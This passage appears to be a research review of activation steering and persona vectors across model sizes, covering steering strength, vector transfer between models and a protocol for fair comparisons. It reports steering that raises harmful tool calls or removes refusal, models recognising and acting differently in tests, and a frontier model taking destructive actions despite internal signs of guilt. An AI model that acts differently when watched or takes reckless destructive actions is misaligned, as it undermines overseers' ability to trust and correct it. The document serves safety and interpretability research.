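Measuring distance and push could answer the question more directly, but no published work compares either across different sizes of one model family. Lu and colleagues came closest to measuring push when they steered three models away from the assistant during role-play. Repeating this in several sizes of one family, with the steering scaled to the norm of each model's activations, would show whether steering moves larger models away from the assistant more easily.

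The base models would need the same measurements. If the roles are further apart in larger base models, but the assistant stands out just as much after post-training at every size, then larger models have a more varied set of characters and the assistant keeps the same special status among them. If the assistant stands out less in the larger instruct models and a weaker push moves them away from it, the original argument's conclusion would be correct, though differences in post-training could still be the cause.

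## Whether steering controls larger models as well as smaller ones

The minimum steering strength that moves a model away from the assistant persona is only one measure of how well steering controls it. A developer also needs to know how far steering can shift a trait before the text becomes incoherent, what else it damages, and how often it fails. Comparisons between model sizes usually cover only one or two of these, and most concern refusal, simple concepts or reasoning habits rather than persona traits.

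### Four measures of control

Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of a typical activation. Response is the change in a trait score per unit of relative strength. For example, if a vector half as long as a typical activation raises the evil score from 10 to 40, the response is 30/0.5 = 60 points per unit.

Range is the largest change in a trait score that steering can produce while the text stays coherent. *Persona Dosing* (2026) measures it using the highest trait score among settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, choosing the setting on one set of questions and measuring the trait on another. A model that responds more strongly to steering can still have a smaller range. For example, if model A gains 60 points per unit of steering strength but becomes incoherent beyond a strength of 0.5, its range is 30 points. If model B gains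 only 40 points per unit but stays coherent up to a strength of 1, its range is 40 points.

*How Far Can You Steer?* measured the side effects of steering, meaning losses in other abilities, on three general tests. It chose the strongest steering that kept these losses within a fixed limit, then repeated the measurements on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the target behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Even these settings could harm abilities that the three tests don't measure.

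Reliability is the share of prompts on which steering moves the trait in the intended direction. Suppose a vector adds 20 points on 60 prompts and subtracts 5 on the other 40. The average gain is 10 points, but the vector moves the trait the wrong way on 40% of prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) warned about such averages early on in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They found that, for some concepts, incidental biases strongly influenced which prompts a vector worked on, and reasonable changes to the prompt could stop it from working.

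### Conflicting results for Llama

The main evidence that larger models are harder to steer comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They extracted refusal vectors from the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models and added or subtracted them at one layer at a time. They then measured how often each model chose to refuse in two-choice questions about harmful requests. For a model with x billion parameters, they summarised the largest effect as

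largest effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so almost all of the decline is between the two smaller models. It has three adjustable numbers for only three models, so it can describe the results but can't show whether the decline is exponential.

The team scaled the vectors to a common length rather than in proportion to each model's activations, so the steering may have been weaker in the larger models. At every model size, subtracting the vector had more effect than adding it, perhaps because the chat models already tended to refuse and had little room to refuse more.

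In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result for larger models. They steered Llama 3 8B and 70B along the Big Five personality traits and several other dispositions, such as honesty and power-seeking. The largest average effect was about the same in both models. Steering increased the intended behaviour at coefficients up to 2 in the 8B model and up to 6 in the 70B model, and the smaller model's text became incoherent at much lower coefficients.

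The range of coefficients could be wider in the large model only because the vector is shorter relative to that model's activations. If the vector is 30% as long as a typical activation in the small model and 10% as long in the large one, a coefficient of 2 in the small model and 6 in the large one both add a vector 60% as long as a typical activation. Llama 3 70B also judged the coherence of all the answers, including its own.

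The 70B model wrote more coherently under steering than the 8B model, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 8.4%, while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%. Both changes were measured at a coefficient of 2, with vectors based on 89 examples. Steering made no obvious difference to either model's behaviour on realistic questions unlike those used to extract the vectors.

### What happens when the strengths are comparable

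Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed that the units used to measure steering strength can easily produce a trend with model size. They steered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed coefficient and layer, the effect appeared to grow steadily across the Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B. But the steering vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relationship to model size.

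They then set the strength relative to the activations and chose the best layer and strength using separate concepts. They also switched to measuring how much steering raised the log probability of the target, such as Paris, compared with a control, such as Tokyo. After these changes, the effect increased by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), but the trend was no longer statistically significant.

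Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. For comparison, the whole effect in Qwen3 32B was 4.9. Steering also worked in the other four models with 24 billion parameters or more, but the effects had no consistent relationship with model size. The smallest was 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B and the largest was 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B.

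Wu and colleagues point out that unscaled vectors can make steering seem to weaken with model size as easily as they can make it seem to strengthen. This is a good reason to doubt the Llama 2 trend. It is also a reason to doubt the finding in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) that steering improved with size in the Pythia family. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the average increase in the target word's probability grew from 0.011 to 0.037, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, though it stopped rising at 2.8 billion parameters.

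For persona traits, the closest comparison covers only small models. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured the average trait score that each model reached at a coherence of 80:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona vectors | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Best method trained to imitate prompting | 91.8 | 99.1 | 87.2 |

The larger Llama model scored slightly higher with both methods, but the choice of method affected scores far more than model size did. The 3B model's score of 46.1 was therefore limited mostly by the vector, not by the model's size.

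A model's family can also matter more than its size. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) steered three models along eight thinking styles from Carl Jung's theory of personality. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering could move the scores for three styles by about 50 points on a 100-point scale. In Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, no score moved by more than 25 points, but in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, two scores moved by more than 38. Most of the movement was downwards because the unsteered models already scored highly.

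None of these studies compares the reliability of steering across several sizes of one model family. Hao and colleagues report that the largest effect varied slightly less between behaviours at 70B than at 8B (standard deviations of 9.5 and 10.1 percentage points), but this spread doesn't measure how often steering fails on individual prompts.

### Carrying a vector to a wider model

A vector from a small model has too few entries to add to a wider one, so researchers convert it with a learned linear map, as Syed did between model families. From both models' activations on the same ordinary texts, they fit a matrix W and a constant vector b so that

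activation in the large model ≈ W × activation in the small model + b

The matrix W that converts a vector from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B model has 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 33.6 million entries. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) first reduced each model's activations to 256 principal components, so they only had to fit a 256 × 256 matrix between the two sets of components, with about 65,500 entries.

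A steering vector is a difference between activations, so b cancels when we convert it:

(W × p + b) − (W × q + b) = W × (p − q)

For example, let W have the rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It converts the toy malice vector (3, 4) into (6, 4, 7), which we can add to the activations of a model with three numbers per token. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead keeps the constant term in its conversion formula, which adds the same vector to every converted direction.

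Two results from 2025 suggested that steering can be transferred from smaller models to larger ones by mapping between their internal representations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of Gemma 2 2B's replies and converted them for Gemma 2 9B. According to Bonás and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues used learned maps to transfer safety interventions from smaller to larger models.

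Bonás and colleagues tested a direction for harmful tool calls, such as using software to exclude job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They fitted the maps only on harmless requests. The table shows the increase in the rate of harmful calls, in percentage points, from adding the converted direction and from adding a direction extracted from the larger model itself.

| Transfer | Converted direction | Larger model's own direction |
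|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

The team chose the strength separately for each direction, and in Llama 70B the model's own direction had twice the strength of the converted one. The differences therefore don't measure how much the conversion lost. The controls also make the Llama result harder to interpret. Random directions had almost no effect, but a direction computed from shuffled behaviour labels raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the converted direction did. Subtracting the converted direction reduced harmful calls by 12 to 39 points, depending on which language model judged them.

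### A direction carried to 235 billion parameters

The transfer across the widest range of model sizes comes from *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which found a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes the model continue with a solution instead of stopping to check it. Vitenko mapped the direction into three larger Qwen3 models and added it at paragraph breaks in their reasoning. Steering strengths are relative to the length of each model's activation vectors. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 400 standard mathematics problems and 128 competition problems.

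| Model | Relative strength | Tokens saved on standard problems | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B (3B active) | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B (22B active) | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings are similar partly because Vitenko used separate problems to tune each strength to come close to the 1.7B model's saving. The 235B model received twice the relative strength of the 8B and 30B models, so its response per unit of relative strength looks much weaker, at about 23 percentage points compared with 43 and 40.

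But this calculation is misleading when the effect has levelled off. In another test of the 1.7B model, halving the strength reduced the saving only from 32.2% to 29.8%, which nearly doubled the response per unit. A fair comparison would use low strengths, where the effect is still roughly proportional to strength. The 235B model's usable range also had a clear limit, as 39% of its answers to competition problems reached the token limit at a strength of 2.

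The larger models lost little accuracy on the standard problems, where they started at 98% to 99%. Every model lost accuracy on the competition problems, which are a better test of side effects. Only the 8B model's loss was clearly smaller than the 1.7B model's.

Vitenko's controls support the transfer more strongly than the controls for harmful tool calls do. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer. Vitenko also used a second method, which averages activations before ordinary steps and before checks. A direction found this way in the 1.7B model and converted to the 8B model reduced token use by 22.0%, about four fifths of the 26.7% reduction from a direction extracted from the 8B model itself.

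This is good evidence that steering can work in a model with more than 100 billion total parameters. Steering may not work for every disposition, since steering along a preference direction had about one-fifteenth as much effect in Qwen-3.5-122B as in Gemma-3-27B. No one appears to have run a comparable test of an evil vector, a sycophancy vector or the Assistant Axis at this scale.

### Why larger models might resist steering

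Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. For example, a vector of length 5 is 10% as long as an activation of length 50. If later layers increase the activation's length to 200 without amplifying the vector, the vector is 2.5% as long as the activation. But later layers can also amplify the vector, so a deeper model is not necessarily harder to steer.

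Another possible reason is that several directions may control the same behaviour, as Winninger's results suggest for refusal in some of the larger Qwen3 models. This redundancy should make a behaviour harder to remove but not necessarily harder to cause.

A model may also correct itself while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models how to do everyday tasks while steering them towards unrelated subjects. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability by discussing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer 3.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2.

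The team adjusted the steering strength so that first attempts were about equally poor in every model, which makes the comparison fairer. But they steered Llama 70B at 41% of its depth and the other models at 48% to 62%, which left Llama 70B more layers to counteract the vector. Gemma 2 27B corrected itself less than 1% of the time, and the team could not separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture or training.

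Self-correction depends largely on the text already in the response. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama 70B the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. Under steering, it successfully corrected itself 3.8% of the time. Turning off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced this rate to 2.8%, while telling the model to stop if it went off topic raised it to 14.8%.

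These experiments used irrelevant topics, so they don't show whether a large model would reject a malicious persona in the same way. Zeng and colleagues saw gpt-oss-20b change direction in its reasoning when they steered it towards evil, so a model doesn't need 70 billion parameters to do something similar. Even in Llama 70B, explicit correction is too rare to explain a large drop in the average effect of steering.

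### Why larger models might be easier to steer

Larger models may represent some concepts more cleanly. Billa argues that a steering vector works when the model's output weights convert it into a higher probability for the intended words. To test this, Billa applied the output weights to the activations at each layer and measured how often they gave the right word. In each of five models, concepts with higher accuracy on this test tended to have a larger maximum steering effect (rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concepts).

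In the Pythia models, average accuracy at the best layer rose from 0.055 in the smallest model to 0.118 in the largest. This may explain why steering improved with size, but the result concerns single words. A persona affects many words across an answer, so it may depend less on a direct link to particular outputs.

Cleaner representations should also make vectors easier to extract. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 models towards different rhymes. For the most capable models, a few examples or even one pair was enough to produce an effective vector, while less capable models benefited from more. A developer might therefore need less data to find a working vector for a large model than for a small one, even if the vector has to be applied just as strongly.

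A deeper model also has more layers at which to intervene. For example, Lu and colleagues capped activations in 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B at once. Ali and colleagues found that the best layer for adding the refusal vector and the best layer for subtracting it were two layers apart at 7B, one apart at 13B and the same at 70B. They think this may allow more precise steering of larger models, but three models and one behaviour are little evidence for that.

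### Steering inside frontier models

Anthropic has steered some of its most capable models, though mainly to investigate them. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering towards positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Steering towards negative emotions or a rigorous persona had the opposite effect. A developer who made an assistant more cheerful could therefore also make it more likely to take destructive actions.

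The same summary describes an automated system that monitored training and flagged conversations in which a feature's activity was in the top 1%. One feature, which represented guilt and shame over wrongdoing, became active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model's internals indicated it was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them.

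Anthropic also suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested. This modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, according to a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The model might therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Another possibility is that the model uses the same representations to recognise misuse, so suppressing them would make it worse at recognising misuse outside tests too.

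Steering has also been considered as a safeguard in a public product. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), quotes Anthropic's plan to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models without telling users, using methods that included steering vectors and changes to prompts. After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and switched to visibly passing such requests to an older model.

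Outsiders have no access to the models' weights or activations, so they can't repeat these experiments, calculate the relative strength of the steering, try other layers or compare a steering vector with random ones. Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' parameter counts, so its results can't be used to show how control changes with size. Outsiders can test how a closed model behaves, but if its developer steers it without saying so, they can't separate the effect of the steering from the underlying model's behaviour.

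## What can go wrong when persona vectors are compared across sizes

Even with full access to the models, researchers can find a size trend that their method created, or miss a real one. Errors can enter at every stage, from choosing the models to generating the answers used to extract the persona vectors.

### Which answers pass the filter

A persona vector is computed only from answers that pass a filter for the trait, and usually for coherence. The filter tends to remove different answers from models of different sizes. A small model may fail to write a coherent evil answer, while a model with stronger safety training may refuse to write one. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers but Qwen3-8B did not.

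Suppose half the extraction questions are about money and half are about violence. A small model writes usable evil answers to 30% of the questions on each topic. A large model refuses every question about violence but gives usable evil answers to 90% of those about money. The small model's vector then represents both kinds of evil, while the large model's mostly represents greed. If the test questions are about violence, the large model will seem harder to steer, although nobody has extracted the relevant vector from it.

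The answers that pass can also show the trait more strongly in one model than in the other. If their average evil score is 60 in the small model and 90 in the large one, and activations change in proportion to the score, the large model's vector will be about 1.5 times as long. The same steering coefficient will then change the large model's activations more.

The form of the prompt has a large effect on how many answers pass. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B, 72% of the generated pairs passed with character descriptions, 28% with stories and 14% with dialogues. A low pass rate need not mean a weak vector, since some vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates steered as well as later ones. But it leaves fewer answers to average, and the extra noise makes vectors look less alike. For two independent extractions of the same vector,

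expected cosine similarity ≈ s² / (s² + E/n)

where s is the length of the true vector, n is the number of pairs and E is the average squared length of the noise in one pair. If s is 10 and E is 2,500, the similarity is 0.8 with 100 pairs and 0.5 with 25. A researcher could easily conclude that the larger model represents evil more consistently, when it only supplied more usable answers.

To control for this, researchers can use only the questions for which every model gave usable answers, and keep the same number of answers from each model. They can also run every model on the same answers, as Lu and colleagues did when they ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on text from the instruct version. The comparison then doesn't depend on what each model can write or refuses to write, though the text may be more natural for some models than for others.

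Missing answers affect tests as well as extraction. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) asked 11 models whether each of 400 prompts came from a test or from ordinary use. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable reply to only 60% of the prompts, and 50.8% of those replies were correct. Its accuracy on all 400 prompts could be from about 30% to 70%, depending on how it would have answered the rest. The Qwen and Gemma models gave usable replies to every prompt.

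### Judges and answer length

The model that writes the extraction prompts seems to matter fairly little. Feng and colleagues report that vectors for Llama 3 8B still worked well when small open models wrote the prompts. The model that judges the answers can matter more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their comparison of evil vectors with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge for both filtering and testing. The vectors hardly changed, but their effects ranked in a different order. The table shows the average increase in the evil score.

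| Text used to extract the vector | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| Stories | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| Dialogues | 9.9 | 19.2 |

One judge rates the dialogue vector the weakest, and the other rates it the strongest. The ranking of two model sizes could also depend on the judge if the models express a trait in different styles and a judge is more sensitive to one style.

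Human checks only partly address this. In the same study, two people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91% of the pairs of answers they compared, but the judge had scored one answer in each pair below 20 and the other above 70. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge scores middling answers, which may be where models of different sizes differ most. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard, a judge calibrated against a panel that humans had validated.

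Judge models may also give higher scores to their own output. To avoid this, Zeng and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini as judges of answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two judges' scores followed similar trends, but the comparison covered only three traits.

Answer length can change a persona vector, because researchers average activations over the tokens of each answer. Suppose evil answers differ from helpful ones by 8 units in each of the first 50 tokens and don't differ after that. A small model that writes 50 tokens per answer would then have a vector of magnitude 8, while a large model that writes 200 would have one of magnitude 2. Averaging over the same number of tokens in every model removes this difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, which has a similar effect.

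### Models that suspect a test

Many persona evaluations are obviously artificial, and a model that recognises one as a test may hide the trait the researcher wants to measure. If larger models do this more often, steering will seem less effective on them.

An evil persona vector may also include the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as well as its malice, because a system prompt that demands evil behaviour looks more like part of a test than one that asks for helpfulness. The vector is the difference between the two prompts' averages, so the suspicion cancels out if both prompts arouse it equally.

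Studies disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising tests. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they extracted a direction that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones and measured how well it separated them. They concluded that separation improves with model size, following a power law.

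However, most of the families had only one or two sizes, and the team excluded Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. They suggested that this may have been because the Qwen models had seen test data during training. The chat format also affected the results. In gpt-oss-20b, the default format gave a substantially clearer separation than two alternatives.

Manek used a similar method with more sizes per family and found no such law. The separation score in the table is the probability that a random prompt of one kind has a higher projection than a random prompt of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance level.

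| Model | Separation score at best layer | Relative depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
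| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |

Comparing only the 0.5B and 32B Qwen models would show a slight increase with size, while comparing only the 3B and 32B models would show a decrease. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test questions and found none, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

Suspicion of being tested is common in the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic hasn't disclosed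 these models' sizes, so the trend is across releases and not necessarily across sizes. cheema also points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which is needed to correct for it.

In open models, researchers can measure how strongly the model treats each prompt as a test, include questions that resemble ordinary requests, and check how much a persona vector overlaps with the direction associated with being tested.

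### What else the vector represents

A persona vector may represent the instruction to show a trait rather than the trait itself. The system prompt that tells the model to be evil is still in the context while the model writes its answer, and attention can carry information from it to every token of the answer. If larger models represent their instructions more clearly, their vectors will look stronger even if the models represent malice no better than small ones do.

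One check is to remove the system prompt, have the model read the same answers again, and recompute the vector, which must then come from the answers alone. Nadaf's experiment did the reverse, keeping the answers identical and changing the description of the speaker to isolate the description's effect. If the two methods give similar vectors in a large model but not in a small one, that is a difference between sizes that the usual pipeline would miss.

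The vector may also represent style. *Steering at the Source* identifies a small set of attention heads, called Style Modulation Heads, and reports that steering only these heads controls the persona with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. Some of the incoherence from residual-stream steering may therefore come from changes that aren't needed to control the persona. If steering causes more of these unneeded changes at one model size than at another, that model will tolerate less steering, even if the trait is equally easy to control in both.

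Researchers usually extract trait vectors from the default assistant, but the same trait may have a different vector when the model is playing another character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this directly by prompting a model to adopt different personas and extracting the trait vectors again under each one. The vectors for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the active persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes worked.

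The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may get worse as a model moves away from its assistant persona, which is when developers most need them. This could also create a false trend across model sizes. Moderate evidence suggests that larger models play assigned characters more fully. If so, a vector extracted from the default assistant might work less well in a large model during role-play, even though the model still has a good direction for the trait. To detect this, researchers could extract the vector under several personas at each size and test each vector under all of them.

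A direction can even reverse its meaning during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role-play about chakras in which the model ends up calling itself a god. A direction that separated true from false answers kept working for general questions, but for questions about the subject of the conversation, true answers looked false and false ones looked true. Tests that use only general questions would not detect this reversal.

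### Equal coefficients and unequal pushes

The most common error when comparing steering across model sizes is to use the same raw coefficient in every model. Suppose typical activations have a length of 50 in a small model and 200 in a large one, and the persona vectors have lengths of 10 and 20. With a coefficient of 2, the researcher adds a vector of length 20 to the small model and 40 to the large one. These additions are 40% of the typical activation length in the small model and 20% in the large one.

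Suppose both models' evil scores rise by one point for each percentage point of relative steering strength. The small model gains 40 points and the large one gains 20. The large model looks half as steerable, but only because its relative steering strength was half as large.

Zeng and colleagues used the same raw coefficients in their audit of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. At the highest coefficient, scores for general traits rose by an average of 21.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of that gap may exist because the same coefficient changed one model's activations more than the other's, relative to their usual size.

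Relative strength is a better measure, but it is imperfect because the typical length of an activation depends on which tokens we measure. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt but steered the tokens of the answer. If the ratio between the typical lengths at those two places varies with model size, steering at the same relative strength still doesn't push all the models quite equally.

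Model width also affects how large a push is compared with the usual variation along the persona vector. If activations of length L varied equally in all d directions, their typical projection on any one direction would be L/√d. A push of half an activation's length would then be √d/2 times the typical projection, or 32 times at a width of 4,096 and 45 times at 8,192. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so researchers should measure the spread of projections on the persona vector and also report the push as a multiple of that spread.

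Even when steering strength is scaled correctly for each model, testing only one strength can give a misleading comparison. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports tests with coefficients from 1 to 20, in which trait scores typically peaked at moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. If a small model peaks at a relative strength of 0.3 and a large one at 0.6, testing at only one of those strengths favours the model that peaks there.

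Sometimes no single steering strength works in every model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered later checkpoints of Apertus-8B towards evil at a relative strength of 0.5, but had to use 0.2 for early checkpoints because these became incoherent at 0.5. Part of any increase from the early to the later checkpoints could therefore come from the stronger steering. Small models might likewise become incoherent at strengths that work in larger ones.

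Comparing models at the same coherence avoids this problem, but the result can depend on the level chosen. With one of the trained vectors in *Steer Like the LLM*, the average trait score at a coherence of 80 was 64.8 for Llama 3.2 3B and 87.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. When each model was steered to the coherence it had when prompted for the trait, the scores were 43.8 and 42.9, so the larger model no longer had an advantage. Researchers should therefore report the whole curve of trait score against coherence.

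Trends as model size changes may also differ between steering and prompting. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in four models from three families and found that they exposed different safety weaknesses, depending on the architecture. Testing with only one method could miss a model's main weakness.

### Chance similarities and best layers

Vectors from models of different widths have no cosine similarity with each other, so researchers often compare similarities within each model, such as the one between its evil and sycophancy vectors. But the similarity that arises by chance depends on width. To see why, take two random unit vectors with d entries and choose the first as one of the axes. The cosine similarity is then the second vector's entry on that axis. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and the typical size of the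 cosine is

1/√d

The cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, where d is the width of the model's hidden state. This is 0.0156 in Llama 3 8B (d = 4,096) and 0.011 in Llama 3 70B (d = 8,192). A similarity of 0.03 is therefore 1.9 times the typical chance value in the smaller model and 2.7 times in the larger one. Unrelated traits will also look slightly more separate in the wider model, even if that model doesn't distinguish them any better.

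These figures usually underestimate the chance similarity between real persona vectors because activations vary more in some directions than in others. If all the variation were spread equally over 100 directions, the typical chance similarity would be 0.1 at any width. Researchers can get a better baseline from the model's own activations by repeatedly shuffling the "trait" and "no trait" labels, recomputing the vectors, and measuring their similarity.

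The choice of layer can also create an apparent trend with model size. In Manek's results, the best layer is near the end of the 3B Qwen model and near the start of the 14B and 32B models, so testing every model at the same relative depth would favour some sizes. Testing every layer and keeping the best avoids this problem but favours deeper models, because a large random error is more likely among more layers. Suppose that steering has no effect at any layer, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 32 layers will show an apparent effect of about 10 points, and the best of 80 about 12. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real bias would be smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another removes this bias.

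A direction may also score highest at a layer where it represents something other than the intended concept. Manek computed each direction at the letter of the chosen answer, A or B. The 14B and 32B models scored highest in the first few layers, where the direction may mostly represent the letters and the separation may come from differences in wording. Manek interprets the shift in the best layer cautiously and notes that only interventions could show whether the models use the information.

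### Differences between the models

Even if a difference between two models is measured perfectly, size may not be its cause, because models in the same family often also differ in training data, distillation and post-training. Post-training is a particular concern because it can weaken a model's response to steering, and it generally did so less in Apertus-8B than in OLMo-3-7B. If a developer gives its largest model more preference training, the effect of that training could be mistaken for an effect of size. Comparing the base models as well would help separate the two.

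Fine-tuning with the same LoRA rank at every size trains a smaller share of the parameters in wider models. In a square weight matrix of width d, LoRA with rank r trains 2r/d as many parameters as full fine-tuning. At rank 32, this is 1.6% for a width of 4,096 and 0.8% for 8,192. Drake and Eberstadt found more misalignment at lower ranks in a single model, so keeping the rank fixed could make larger models look more susceptible to emergent misalignment.

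Increasing the rank in proportion to width isn't obviously the right comparison either, because learning a narrow task may take a fixed number of directions, however wide the model is. Researchers should test both a fixed rank and a rank proportional to width.

### A protocol for comparing sizes

A comparison that dealt with all of these problems would be expensive but feasible for models of moderate size. Zeng and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive sweep takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait. At that rate, four traits, five sizes and three repetitions would take 600 GPU-hours, and the larger models would add to this. The protocol could be as follows:

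1. Choose at least five sizes from one family with the same training data, architecture and post-training recipe, and test both base and instruct models. If size had no effect, five results would increase steadily by chance only one time in 120.
2. Extract vectors from the same questions in every model, with equal numbers of answers and tokens. Report how many answers passed the filter, and repeat the extraction with one set of answers that all the models read.
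3. Extract the vectors again without the system prompt and under several personas, and check whether the prompts make some models suspect a test.
4. Steer at every layer with a range of relative strengths. Choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and measure the effect on another.
5. Report the trait score across the whole range of coherence, along with side effects and the share of prompts on which steering fails.
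6. At each size, repeat the steering with random vectors and with vectors from shuffled labels, using the same lengths and layers.
7. For fine-tuned models, compare sizes at the same training loss, and test LoRA with both a fixed rank and a rank proportional to width.
8. Repeat the extraction and any fine-tuning with several random seeds. Use at least two judges from different developers, and have people check middling scores without knowing which model wrote the answers.
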